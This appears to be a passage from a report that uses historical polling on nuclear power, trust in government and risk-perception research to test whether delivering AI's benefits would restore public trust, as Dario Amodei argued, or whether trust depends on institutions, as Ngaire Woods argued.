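# Public distrust of nuclear power, GM food, vaccines and social media, and what it predicts for AI

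## The claim that benefits will restore trust, and how to test it

Public trust in a technology is people's willingness to rely on those who build, sell and oversee it when they cannot check it themselves. Hardly anyone can inspect a reactor or review vaccine trial data, so most people judge the companies and officials in charge instead. Over the past half-century, many people in rich countries came to distrust nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, some vaccines and social media. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, alarmed many people in the 1970s but later became routine medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) reached a mass audience in the early 2020s, and much of the American public soon came to view it unfavourably.

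AI executives disagree about why. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast in August 2026 that the industry had explained AI's benefits badly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had given a different answer eight days earlier in a long post on the social network X. He was replying to an investor named Baker, who had accused him of turning the public against AI with his warnings, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) recounts.

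The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the central passage on his blog. In it, Amodei wrote that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and suspect all of them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said the causes go back decades and AI is only the latest occasion for this distrust. He argued that marketing will not help, because most people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a deception. He wrote, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises.

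*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei also backed an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and promised to stay honest about risks until there were results to point to. But in his account, the results win trust back, while oversight is meant to deal with AI's dangers and constrain the companies' power.

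Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had given a related warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Unless AI improved health, education and the efficiency of government and business, he said, the industry would "lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on it, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers to get to a point...* (2026). He also said that for AI not to be a bubble, its benefits had to be "much more evenly spread", a condition missing from Amodei's post and reported in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). Nadella was talking about permission to carry on, which the public can give to a company it does not trust.

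Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, argued in a July 2026 column carried by The Manila Times that trust in a technology depends largely on confidence in the institutions that develop, market and regulate it. Her best evidence is vaccines. Their benefits were established long ago, and no new finding has overturned the science, yet the share of Americans who call vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. She blames declining trust in institutions and sources of information. If she is right, the public can lose trust in a technology even when it delivers all the benefits its makers promised.

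Woods also points to South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are keener on AI than in the United States. In each of them, at least half of respondents to the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international poll, trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent in the United States. This comparison is weak evidence, because the four countries she picked differ from the United States in many other ways. Fast economic growth, for example, may lead people both to welcome new technology and to think well of their government.

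If Amodei is right, an AI company should put its effort into medicine, but if Woods is right, it should help build regulators the public believes and stop undermining existing ones. Evidence from earlier technologies can help decide between these positions, but only if we are clear about what "trust" means, because people in this debate use the word for several different things.

### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance, use and legitimacy

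A woman who takes an island's only ferry to work every morning *uses* it, but she has no other way to reach the mainland, so her use is almost no evidence of her opinion. She *accepts* the ferry if she thinks the island should have one, or at least puts up with the noise and diesel fumes. She *trusts* the company if she is willing to board without seeing the hull inspection report, which she couldn't interpret anyway. The company is *trustworthy* if it inspects the hull properly.

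Any of these can change without the others changing. After a near-miss that the company covered up, she may trust it less but ride it more often, because the island's school has closed and her children now travel too. People can also fully trust a company for years while it skips its inspections.

*Legitimacy* is about who decides. The island council awarded the route, and she may recognise its right to do so even if she would have picked another bidder. If she recognises it because the boats have run well, political theorists call this *output legitimacy*. If she recognises it because the council held open hearings, published the bids and has to face voters, that is *procedural legitimacy*. Benefits can also be delivered or perceived. If measurements show that the new boat cuts the crossing by twenty minutes, that is a *delivered benefit*. The *perceived benefit* is much smaller if the islanders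 believe that only the owners of holiday homes gained.

Risk researchers define trust along the same lines. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, define social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for managing a technology or some other matter of public safety. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, add the philosopher Annette Baier's point that someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another's ill will and needs good grounds for not expecting any. Following the political theorist Russell Hardin, they divide those grounds into the other party's motives and its competence.

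Amodei's remedy is much better suited to doubts about a company's competence than to doubts about its motives. Curing a cancer would prove competence, but the suspicion he describes, that companies are always plotting to cheat people, is about motives. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reduces the research on who gets trusted to three qualities: knowledge, concern for the public, and openness. Industry and politicians score lower than scientists and doctors, especially on concern and honesty. A cure might help there too, since keeping a large promise is some evidence that a company means what it says. How much it helped would probably depend on the drug's price and who could get it.

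The philosopher Onora O'Neill questions whether restoring trust is the right goal. She argues that trying to raise trust across the board makes little sense, because trusting a dishonest or incompetent institution is a mistake. The aim should be trustworthy institutions, and evidence that lets people tell which ones they are. Eiser and White draw on her work for the idea that people who lose trust may become sceptical rather than distrust everything. Scepticism is sensible where people have to cooperate with strangers who might exploit them. A fall in trust is therefore not necessarily bad, and would be justified if, for example, the ferry company stopped inspecting its hulls.

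### Slovic's asymmetry principle

The best-known theory of how trust changes comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied how ordinary people judge risk. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that fights over hazardous technology come from a participatory democracy in which social and technological changes steadily destroy trust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. Slovic's *asymmetry principle* holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain.

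Slovic and his colleagues tested this with a questionnaire of 45 short statements about how managers ran a nuclear power plant. Some were good news, such as careful training of employees, and some were bad, such as poor record-keeping. Respondents marked whether each statement would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much. Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later reanalyzed the data using every answer, on a scale from minus 7 to plus 7. On average, respondents said the bad items would lower their trust by 4.73 points and the good items would raise it by 3.07.

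Slovic's explanation is that bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a discovered lie, while good news is vague. He asked how many positive events to count in one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant. People also tend to find bad news more believable, and journalists may report more of it.

The gap is real but smaller than the popular belief that trust vanishes overnight would suggest. If we could add such ratings up, which is doubtful, about three pieces of good news would make up for two of bad. People also rated imaginary events, and nobody followed their trust over time.

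Of the good-news items, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most, and contributions to local charities raised it least. None of the 45 statements mentioned the electricity, so Slovic's study doesn't directly test whether benefits build trust. It does suggest that people respond strongly to having control over the plant.

Eiser and White extended this by sorting the statements into one-off events and standing policies. Among the good items, policies raised trust by 3.64 and events by 2.50. In a second, smaller study on a shorter scale, the figures were 1.69 and 0.83. Eiser and White advised officials to adopt rules that bind their own future conduct, and to publicise those rules rather than particular successes. A single spectacular cure is a very clear example of a good event. It is also far bigger than anything on Slovic's list, though, so the result should worry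 Amodei but doesn't settle the matter.

### Prior attitudes as a filter

Slovic's respondents were judging nuclear power, which many people already disliked, so his result could have two explanations. Bad news may affect everybody more than good news does, which psychologists call a *negativity bias*. Or people may believe whatever fits the opinion they already hold, a *confirmatory bias*, in which case they would accept bad news about an industry they dislike and discount good news about it.

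To separate the two, Eiser and White wrote twelve events, six good and six bad, and told participants that they had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again lowered trust in the nuclear industry more than good news raised it, but the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals. Experiments on food additives had similar results: bad news outweighed good when people already disliked food colourings, while good news tended to count for more with vitamins, which people like.

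The Chernobyl disaster allowed a test outside the laboratory. Eiser and two colleagues had posted a survey about nuclear power to people living roughly 16 kilometres from a plant shortly before the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. They wrote to the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's attitudes before the disaster strongly predicted their attitudes after it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys with a compatible result, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust in the industry shaped how they responded.

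Prior beliefs explain only part of how people respond to news about a technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, presented good and bad news about GM food to 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against it. Those with firm views interpreted the news to fit them, as confirmatory bias predicts, but among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. Persuasion happens mostly in that middle group, so Slovic's asymmetry principle holds where it matters most for winning over a sceptical public.

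James and Marks found a case where trust rebounded quickly. They used British responses to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, on confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies that handle biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40 percent in 1996 to 34 percent in 1999, during a run of food scares, then rose to 50 percent in 2002. Read strictly, the asymmetry principle predicts a slow recovery, but confidence ended well above its 1996 level. James and Marks attribute the rebound partly to prior attitudes and partly to scientific knowledge, since people who knew more science were more likely to trust. This fits poorly with Woods's argument that trust is not simply a function of knowledge. However, the data come from only three surveys, and news coverage of GM crops had also become more favourable after 1999.

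Americans lean negative on AI, and both mechanisms would probably work against restoring their trust. People with firm objections will tend to explain good news away, and the undecided will weigh a scandal more heavily than a success.

### Whether trust causes acceptance or follows from it

Amodei, Woods and Slovic all treat trust as a cause, in that people who trust the managers of a technology think its risk is small and therefore accept it. Researchers call this the *causal chain* account. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, contrast it with an *associationist* account, in which a general feeling about the technology comes first and produces people's opinions of its risks, benefits and regulators. For example, someone who likes the idea of GM food will tell a pollster that the risks are low, the benefits are high and the regulators do a decent job, while someone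 who finds it repellent will say the opposite on all three.

Both accounts predict that trust and acceptance will go together in a survey, so the correlation alone cannot show which is right. Poortinga and Pidgeon compared the two accounts using three sets of British data on GM food. A general good or bad feeling explained much of the correlation among perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance. They concluded that trust in the regulators reflects how acceptable people find GM food rather than determining it.

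The result supports Amodei's claim in one way. If people trust a technology's overseers because they like the technology, then a product they are glad to have should also raise the trust they report, without any institutional reform. But this trust would be a by-product of mood and could be lost as easily as it was gained. It would also be trust in the overseers of one technology, which falls well short of curing a general suspicion of companies and governments.

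Research has not settled which account is right. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the studies and concluded that the importance of trust varies between hazards and between groups of people. He noted that most of the studies are surveys, which give limited information about cause, and called for more experiments. The history of a technology is not an experiment either, but unlike a single survey, it shows the order of events. If acceptance of a technology rose years before trust in its regulators did, the rise in trust cannot have caused the rise in acceptance.

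### Age, period and cohort

Changes in opinion over decades are hard to interpret. Suppose that in a 2020 poll, 30 percent of 20-year-olds say they trust some institution, against 50 percent of 60-year-olds. The gap could be an *age effect*, meaning that people grow more trusting as they get older, or a *cohort effect*, meaning that people born in different years formed different habits of mind while growing up and kept them. Change over time could also be a *period effect*, meaning that an event such as a war or a scandal shifts everyone's opinion at once.

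The figures in the table are invented. The 2020 column shows the poll just described, and the other columns show two different histories that would each have led to that result.

| Age when asked | 2020 poll | 1980, if only age matters | 2000, if only age matters | 1980, if only birth year matters | 2000, if only birth year matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
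| 60 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

In the first past, young people were always wary and grew more trusting as they aged, so the country's overall level of trust stays steady as long as the mix of ages does. In the second past, trust has been falling for forty years. People born in 1960 were 20 in 1980, 40 in 2000 and 60 in 2020, and at every age 50 percent of them trusted the institution. No one changed their mind, but each new generation started ten points below the last, and the older, more trusting people died. A pollster with only the 2020 column cannot tell which past is true.

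Earlier polls rule out one of the two, but the figures could still arise without any effect of birth year. Suppose that everyone gains ten points of trust for each twenty years of ageing, while bad events take ten points from everyone over the same twenty years. Together, these two effects would produce exactly the figures in the last two columns. A person's birth year is the year of the survey minus their age, so no amount of survey data can fully separate straight-line trends in age, survey year and birth year.

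Researchers need outside information, such as the date of a sudden shock or a comparison with a country that was not exposed to it. It also helps to question the same people again, as Eiser did after Chernobyl, because a change in one person over a few months has almost nothing to do with ageing and nothing to do with birth year.

Distrust that comes from recent events can fade within months when events change. Distrust that a generation acquired in its youth may outlast the conduct that caused it, and studies of medical abuses have found distrust that lasted for decades. A cure for cancer might so do less to build trust in AI among people already set in their views than among children who grow up with the cure.

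### Trust in government since 1958

Amodei's claim that distrust goes back decades is easiest to check for government, because American pollsters have asked people since 1958 how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles the answers for the Pew Research Center. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73 percent in 1958 and 77 percent in 1964. By 1974, after the escalation in Vietnam and the Watergate scandal that drove President Nixon from office, it was 36 percent. In September 2025 it was 17 percent.

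"Decades" is accurate, and if anything an understatement. Most of the fall in trust came in the ten years after 1964, before anyone owned a personal computer, so broken promises about technology can hardly have been the main cause. The fall was mainly a period effect, because too few adults die or come of age in ten years for generational replacement to explain a drop of 41 points.

Trust also recovered several times. It rose above 40 percent in the mid-1980s, sank to around 20 percent in 1994, and rose again in the late 1990s as the economy grew. This last recovery is the strongest evidence for Amodei's claim in the series, because many people were getting richer at the time. The sharpest rise followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had nothing to do with benefits. In polls by CBS and The New York Times, trust in the government rose from 31 percent in January of that year to 55 percent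 in late October, then fell back to 36 percent within two years, a very clear period effect. None of the recoveries reached the level of 1964, and since 2007 trust has stayed at around 30 percent or lower.

Trust in government also depends on which party holds the presidency. In May 2024, under a Democratic president, 35 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans trusted the government. By September 2025, under a Republican, 9 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans did. Few federal services can have changed that much for either group in sixteen months. Many respondents seem to be reporting whether their own side is in charge, which a medical breakthrough would not change.

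The American record is not representative of the world. Will Jennings, a political scientist at Southampton, and his co-authors pooled 3,377 national survey results from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019. In the democracies among them, trust in parliaments fell from 1990 to 2019, by about 8 points using one statistical method and about 18 using another, though it appears to have risen in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Trust in governments also fell, but trust in the police rose by 12 to 15 points, and trust in the civil service rose too. Trust in the courts showed no clear trend.

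People in democracies have grown more suspicious of politicians, but not of public institutions in general. Amodei's picture of a public that distrusts everyone fits the United States better than Denmark. The study does not cover the bodies that regulate technology, but these resemble the civil service more than a parliament, so Woods's remedy may have more trust to build on than the American figures alone would suggest. In the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), Jennings says that declining trust "isn't inevitable", and that if citizens distrust the way politicians practise democracy, perhaps the politics should change.

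### Four questions for each technology

If Amodei is right, trust in the people behind a technology should have risen after it delivered its benefits, and because of them. If Woods is right, trust should have followed the conduct and standing of institutions, whether or not there were new benefits. Nuclear power, GM food, vaccines and social media all met with public distrust, and such cases alone can't show how trust is won, so the comparison also includes IVF. Four questions apply to each technology.

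1. **What caused the distrust?** An accident, a cover-up and a general suspicion of government call for different remedies. If people objected to the way officials behaved, a better product may leave the objection standing.
2. **Did the benefits arrive?** Only measured gains count here, and it matters who received them and whether those people noticed. Millions can benefit from a technology, as they do from a vaccine that prevents a disease they never see, without feeling that they have received anything.
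3. **Did trust then rise?** Trust in the companies and regulators has to be kept apart from acceptance of the technology and from its use, and pollsters need to have asked the same question before and after. Where they asked only about support for the technology, a rise may have no bearing on trust.
4. **What else had changed by then?** A new regulator, a war that drove up energy prices or the arrival of a younger generation could each move opinion in the same years as the benefits. Where several of these came together, the benefits can claim at most a share of the credit.

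## Nuclear power in the United States

The American nuclear industry delivered much of what it promised. Its reactors have supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity for more than thirty years, and the worst reactor accident among them killed nobody, although the plants cost far more to build than the industry had forecast. These results did not quickly restore public trust. Support for new plants fell from roughly two-thirds of the public in the mid-1970s to a third or less in 1986, and took decades to recover.

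### Distrust before any large accident

Until 1974, the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping reactors safe. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the agency that took over its safety work, summed up the AEC's approach as "trust the experts" at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). The AEC ran publicity campaigns stressing how well reactors were engineered, and it rarely held public hearings on new reactors because it did not have to. Then it approved Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit whose design had drawn criticism, and the outcry forced more of the licensing process into the open. Industry leaders welcomed the change because they expected people to worry less as they learned more.

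Critics of nuclear power had some reason to worry about its safety. In the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own advisory committee on reactor safety studied the larger plants then being planned. It concluded that a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats and melts, could release radioactivity past the barriers meant to contain it. The AEC had to admit that a disaster was possible, though very unlikely. It then published statistics to show that reactors were much less risky than air travel and other things people accepted. The statistics persuaded few people, and critics later exposed flaws in the method used to produce them.

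The AEC also ran the country's nuclear weapons programme. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, told the same workshop that the agency's secretive, paternal manner backfired, and that anger over fallout from bomb tests led to widespread distrust of it.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave responsibility for safety to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the technology. By then many opponents had given up on federal officials and were campaigning, often successfully, for state and local barriers and referendums. Separating safety regulation from promotion was the kind of reform Woods would recommend, but support for nuclear power kept falling afterward, so an independent regulator was not enough to restore confidence, at least within a few years.

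Many people also saw little benefit to themselves in nuclear power. *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* (Slovic, 1994) describes a 1970s study in which Slovic and his colleagues asked three groups of lay people and a small group of risk professionals to judge 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups rated the benefits of nuclear power as extremely low. Nuclear plants did supply electricity, but few households could have said whether theirs came from nuclear power or coal. Two of the lay groups also rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. When the researchers asked people to describe a typical reactor accident, the answers resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war.

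Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a leading figure in American reactor development, saw the problem earlier than most of his colleagues. In 1976 he wrote that public acceptance "appears to be the question that we missed rather badly". Harris polls in the mid-1970s still found about three supporters of nuclear power for every opponent, but support was weaker for plants nearby. In June 1976, Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans were against having a nuclear plant in their area and 42 percent were not. By October 1978, Harris found 56 percent against and 35 percent in favour, although no American plant had yet had an accident that most people had heard of.

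### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close. Cooling water drained away, and the operators mistook the loss for a leak they already knew about, according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*. The top half of the core collapsed and melted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Little radiation escaped from the site.

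On the first morning of the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, relying on information from the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them that the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened in cinemas less than two weeks before the accident.

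Pollsters began surveying the public within days of the accident. The magazine Resources published a review of more than forty of the polls taken by January 1980. In poll after poll, majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger from the public. Opinion on the NRC was almost evenly split, with 44 percent rating its performance positively and 41 percent negatively. People evidently distinguished the company from its regulator and judged the company more harshly because it had misled them. According to the article *Nuclear reactions*, trust in the nuclear industry was at an all-time low after the accident.

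### How far support fell

CBS News polls show the most dramatic decline in support for nuclear power. In 1977, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, but the share was 46 percent after Three Mile Island and 34 percent after Chernobyl (Ramana 2011, *Nuclear power and the public*). Ramana, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, interprets this as a collapse.

The polls in the Resources review suggest the accident had a milder effect. Before it, Harris found supporters of new plants leading opponents by 26 points. Just afterwards the lead was 1 point. By August it had recovered to 19 points, but it disappeared for a while when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 it was 12 points. On this evidence, the accident cut the lead by about half, and support partly recovered within months. Only about one person in five wanted every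 plant closed.

Three long poll series cover both accidents. *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (ABC News/Washington Post, 2011) includes the full second series, beginning with Harris's early results.

| Pollster | Share who... | Before 1979 | 1979, after Three Mile Island | 1986, after Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | approved of building more plants | 69% (1977) | 46% | 34% |
| Harris, later ABC News/Washington Post | favoured building more plants | 61% (1976) | 44% to 52% | 19% to 28% |
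| Gallup | were not against a plant in their area | 42% (1976) | 33% | 23% |

Polls disagree partly because of their wording. *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*, by Bolsen and Cook, compared decades of polls and found that people are more favourable when the question includes a reason to build. After Chernobyl, support was 34 percent when the question was about building plants "to generate electricity". The ABC News/Washington Post question gave no reason, and support was 28 percent four days after the explosion and 19 percent three weeks later. The difference was smaller in June 2001, when the ABC News/Washington Post pollsters tried both versions. Support was 42 percent without a reason and 46 percent when the question mentioned the country's energy needs.

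Assurances about safety matter far more. The Resources review compared twelve questions that linked new plants to some statement about safety and found that the wording could shift opposition by 40 points. After the accident, between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt to building until safety questions were answered, yet only 21 to 26 percent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. The same person could reasonably give both answers, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could have cited accurate polls that autumn.

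The accident's apparent effect on public opinion also depends on the question asked. When Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were, the share answering "not so safe" was only 2 points higher just after Three Mile Island than six months earlier. When Gallup asked whether to cut back nuclear operations until stricter rules were in place, agreement rose from 40 percent in 1976 to 66 percent after the accident, then fell to 55 percent by 1980. Many people seem to have concluded that the plants were about as safe as they had thought but needed closer oversight.

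Wording cannot explain a fall within a single series, because the question stays the same. CBS first polled in 1977, so its drop to 46 percent includes any change in the two years before the accident, and local opposition had grown a good deal by then. The CBS and Harris figures for spring 1979 nearly agree, and the two series differ mainly in their starting figures.

Support in the Harris and ABC News/Washington Post series fell from 47 percent in November 1980 to 27 percent in April 1983, although there was no major reactor accident in between. A change of polling partner may account for some of the drop, but energy prices and the fear of shortages were also falling. In 1979 Americans had named energy as the country's most important problem after inflation, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's polling archive. A few years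 later many people saw no need to accept the risk of nuclear power. Chernobyl then reduced support from 26 percent in January 1985 to 19 percent in May 1986, a smaller drop than the one between 1980 and 1983.

Chernobyl had a lasting effect in hardening American opinion against nuclear power. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, describes a public that was mostly favourable before Three Mile Island, ambivalent after it and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60 percent still opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. Yet Americans consistently expected nuclear power to be important in the future. Rosa interprets this as a pragmatic wish to keep the option open without using it yet.

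### Repairing the industry

After 1979 the industry and the NRC put less effort into reassuring the public and more into running plants well. Wellock calls this phase "earning trust". The NRC adopted five Principles of Good Regulation (independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability), and companies concentrated on complying with the rules and keeping their reactors running without incident. They hoped that a long record of safe operation would win the trust that advertising had not.

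In December 1979 the utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. It sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other plants, to inspect and grade its members' reactors. Owners have a strong motive to press a badly run competitor to improve, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. INPO is private and funded by the industry, much like the FINRA model that Amodei favours for AI, although the NRC's inspectors work alongside it.

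INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. This probably makes plant managers more candid and may well have made the plants more trustworthy, but it gives outsiders almost no basis for trust. INPO is close to the opposite of what increased trust most in Slovic's questionnaire, a local board with power to close the plant.

James Flynn, a colleague of Slovic's, doubted that the safety record had persuaded anyone. In *Public Trust and the Future of Nuclear Power* (1992), he wrote that the public hardly notices safe operation but is very quick to notice anything that suggests safety is in jeopardy. By then companies had cancelled, postponed or mothballed more than 100 reactors, at a cost of over $15 billion. California voters had closed a working plant by referendum, and New York State had taken over the newly finished $5.5 billion Shoreham plant to dismantle it.

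Wellock is more hopeful, though only over the long run. He told the National Academies workshop that airlines regained public confidence through long stretches without a major crash. He thought extended safe operation was the nuclear industry's best chance too, though trust could be lost again quickly. Public hearings had mostly failed to build it. Members of the public felt muzzled, and the companies resented arguing over technical matters with people they considered unqualified. Ramana replied that governments usually hold such hearings after deciding to build, so they have no incentive to make them fair. If he is right, the American experience is weak evidence against open decision-making, because the public rarely got to decide.

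Regulators also kept their old habit of reassuring the public. Soon after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011, the NRC announced that American plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. Inspectors then checked all 104 reactors and, at a significant number of them, found problems that would have disabled some emergency equipment in an accident.

### The recovery

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* gives the longest recent record from an independent pollster. Since 1994 Gallup has asked whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, which is a favourable wording by the standards above. Support was 57 percent in 1994 and peaked at 62 percent in 2010. It fell to 44 percent by 2016, the only time a majority was opposed, then recovered to 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in March 2025.

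Support for nuclear power has thus returned to its level of fifteen years earlier, a peak that did not last. CBS polls asked whether to build more plants, which draws less support, and approval fell from 57 percent in 2008 to 43 percent within days of the Fukushima accident (Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, *Poll: Support for new nuclear plants drops*, 2011).

In March 2026 Gallup asked a different question, whether the country should put more emphasis on producing energy from various sources. For nuclear power, 46 percent wanted more and 25 percent less, the most favourable result since Gallup first asked in 2013, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). But 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 percent were in favour, compared with 63 and 34 percent in 2001. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones,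 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre nearby, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant.

### Why support came back

Safe electricity cannot account for the swings in American support for nuclear power, because that benefit hardly changed, though it is the explanation that would help Amodei most. American nuclear output has been roughly flat for decades, and the reactors have on average run at full power at least 90 percent of the time in every year since 2004. Over those years support rose, fell by 18 points and rose again by 17.

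The safety record may still have been necessary for the recovery, even if it did not set the timing. Support would probably not have reached 61 percent after a second Three Mile Island. The environmental group ecoAmerica has tracked worries about nuclear power since 2018, and its *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that concern about health and safety has fallen by 7 points, to 73 percent. Concern about waste fell by 12 points, to 72 percent, although the country still has no permanent repository for its spent fuel. People seem to have grown less worried about an unsolved problem, as the associationist account would predict.

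Energy prices explain the changes in support better. Gallup links the low of 2016 to cheap petrol and the rise since 2022 to inflation. Slovic predicted in 1994 that a greater sense of need would raise people's tolerance of nuclear risks, if not their acceptance. Ann Bisconti, who has polled on nuclear power for four decades, reports in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) that 44 percent of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, against 20 percent of everyone else. But Gallup's own figures fit this explanation less well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the supply and price of energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, while support for nuclear power was rising. Perhaps people had stopped worrying about their current bills and started thinking about future demand, since technology companies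 were by then signing deals to power their data centres with nuclear energy, but none of the polls cited here tested this.

Climate concern seems to have contributed less to the rise in support for nuclear power than the industry's advocates hoped. Polls have long found that many people do not connect nuclear power with climate change, and in one poll 44 percent believed that nuclear plants add to global warming. In a 2026 Bisconti poll, only 44 percent associated nuclear energy a lot with clean air. The rise in support between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from Republicans, up 12 points, and independents, up 8. Only 46 percent of Democrats were in favour, compared with 74 percent of Republicans.

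Party loyalty drives trust in the federal government, but it can't fully explain the recovery. Between 2021 and 2026 the share of Democrats wanting more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points, to 42 percent, and the 10-point gap between the parties was the narrowest for any energy source Gallup asked about.

Young people do not explain the rise in support for nuclear power either. Adults aged 18 to 34 favoured a local plant by 50 to 47 percent, while those aged 55 and over opposed one by 59 to 39. The replacement of older people by younger ones may therefore have contributed to the 10-point fall in local opposition over 25 years. But the gap may be an effect of age, since older people are more likely to own a house and worry about its price. The young were also the least likely to want more national emphasis on nuclear power, at 40 percent, compared with 51 percent of the middle-aged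 and 44 percent of the oldest group, according to the detailed tables from Gallup (2026). In ecoAmerica's survey, the strongest supporters were over 65. Support also rose by 17 points in the nine years after 2016, which is too fast for generational replacement to explain.

### Whether trust rose as well

Public acceptance of nuclear power recovered, but there is little good evidence that trust did. The best comes from Bisconti's 2026 survey, which found 77 percent in favour of nuclear energy, 16 points above Gallup's figure a year earlier on nearly the same question. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set up her polling programme in 1983 to guide communications, according to Bisconti Research's own *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*. Her respondents come from an online panel, and her published results have no "don't know" category. Dropping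 the undecided raises Gallup's figure only to about 64 percent, so most of the gap has some other cause.

In the same survey, the NRC ranked second among sources of accurate information about nuclear energy, behind safety experts at a nearby plant. This may not reflect trust in the regulator, since the trade association also made the top five and Bisconti notes that people may be responding to names that sound expert. She describes the present as a "time of distrust". Even in her data, 58 percent had a favourable impression of their nearest plants, and about a fifth had no impression.

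One of Bisconti's experiments supports part of Amodei's case. In 2025 she showed people a graph of how much of the time each kind of power plant runs, and strong support for nuclear power rose from 29 to 44 percent. In 2026 she showed people eight well-liked statements in favour of nuclear power, and strong support rose only from 30 to 33 percent. Measured performance persuaded people more than slogans did, but Bisconti asked for their opinions again in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

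Whatever trust the NRC has gained is now at risk. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules under an executive order that told it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In June its chair, Ho Nieh, had defended the agency's independence while arguing that soaring demand for power required faster licensing, according to Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*. The order restores some of the promotional role that Congress took away from the regulator in 1974. The changes may bring new reactors sooner. But most Americans hold only mild views for or against nuclear power, and if a serious accident followed the relaxation of a rule, they would have good reason to question whether the NRC had put public safety ahead of the industry's interests.

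## Nuclear power after Fukushima in Japan and Germany

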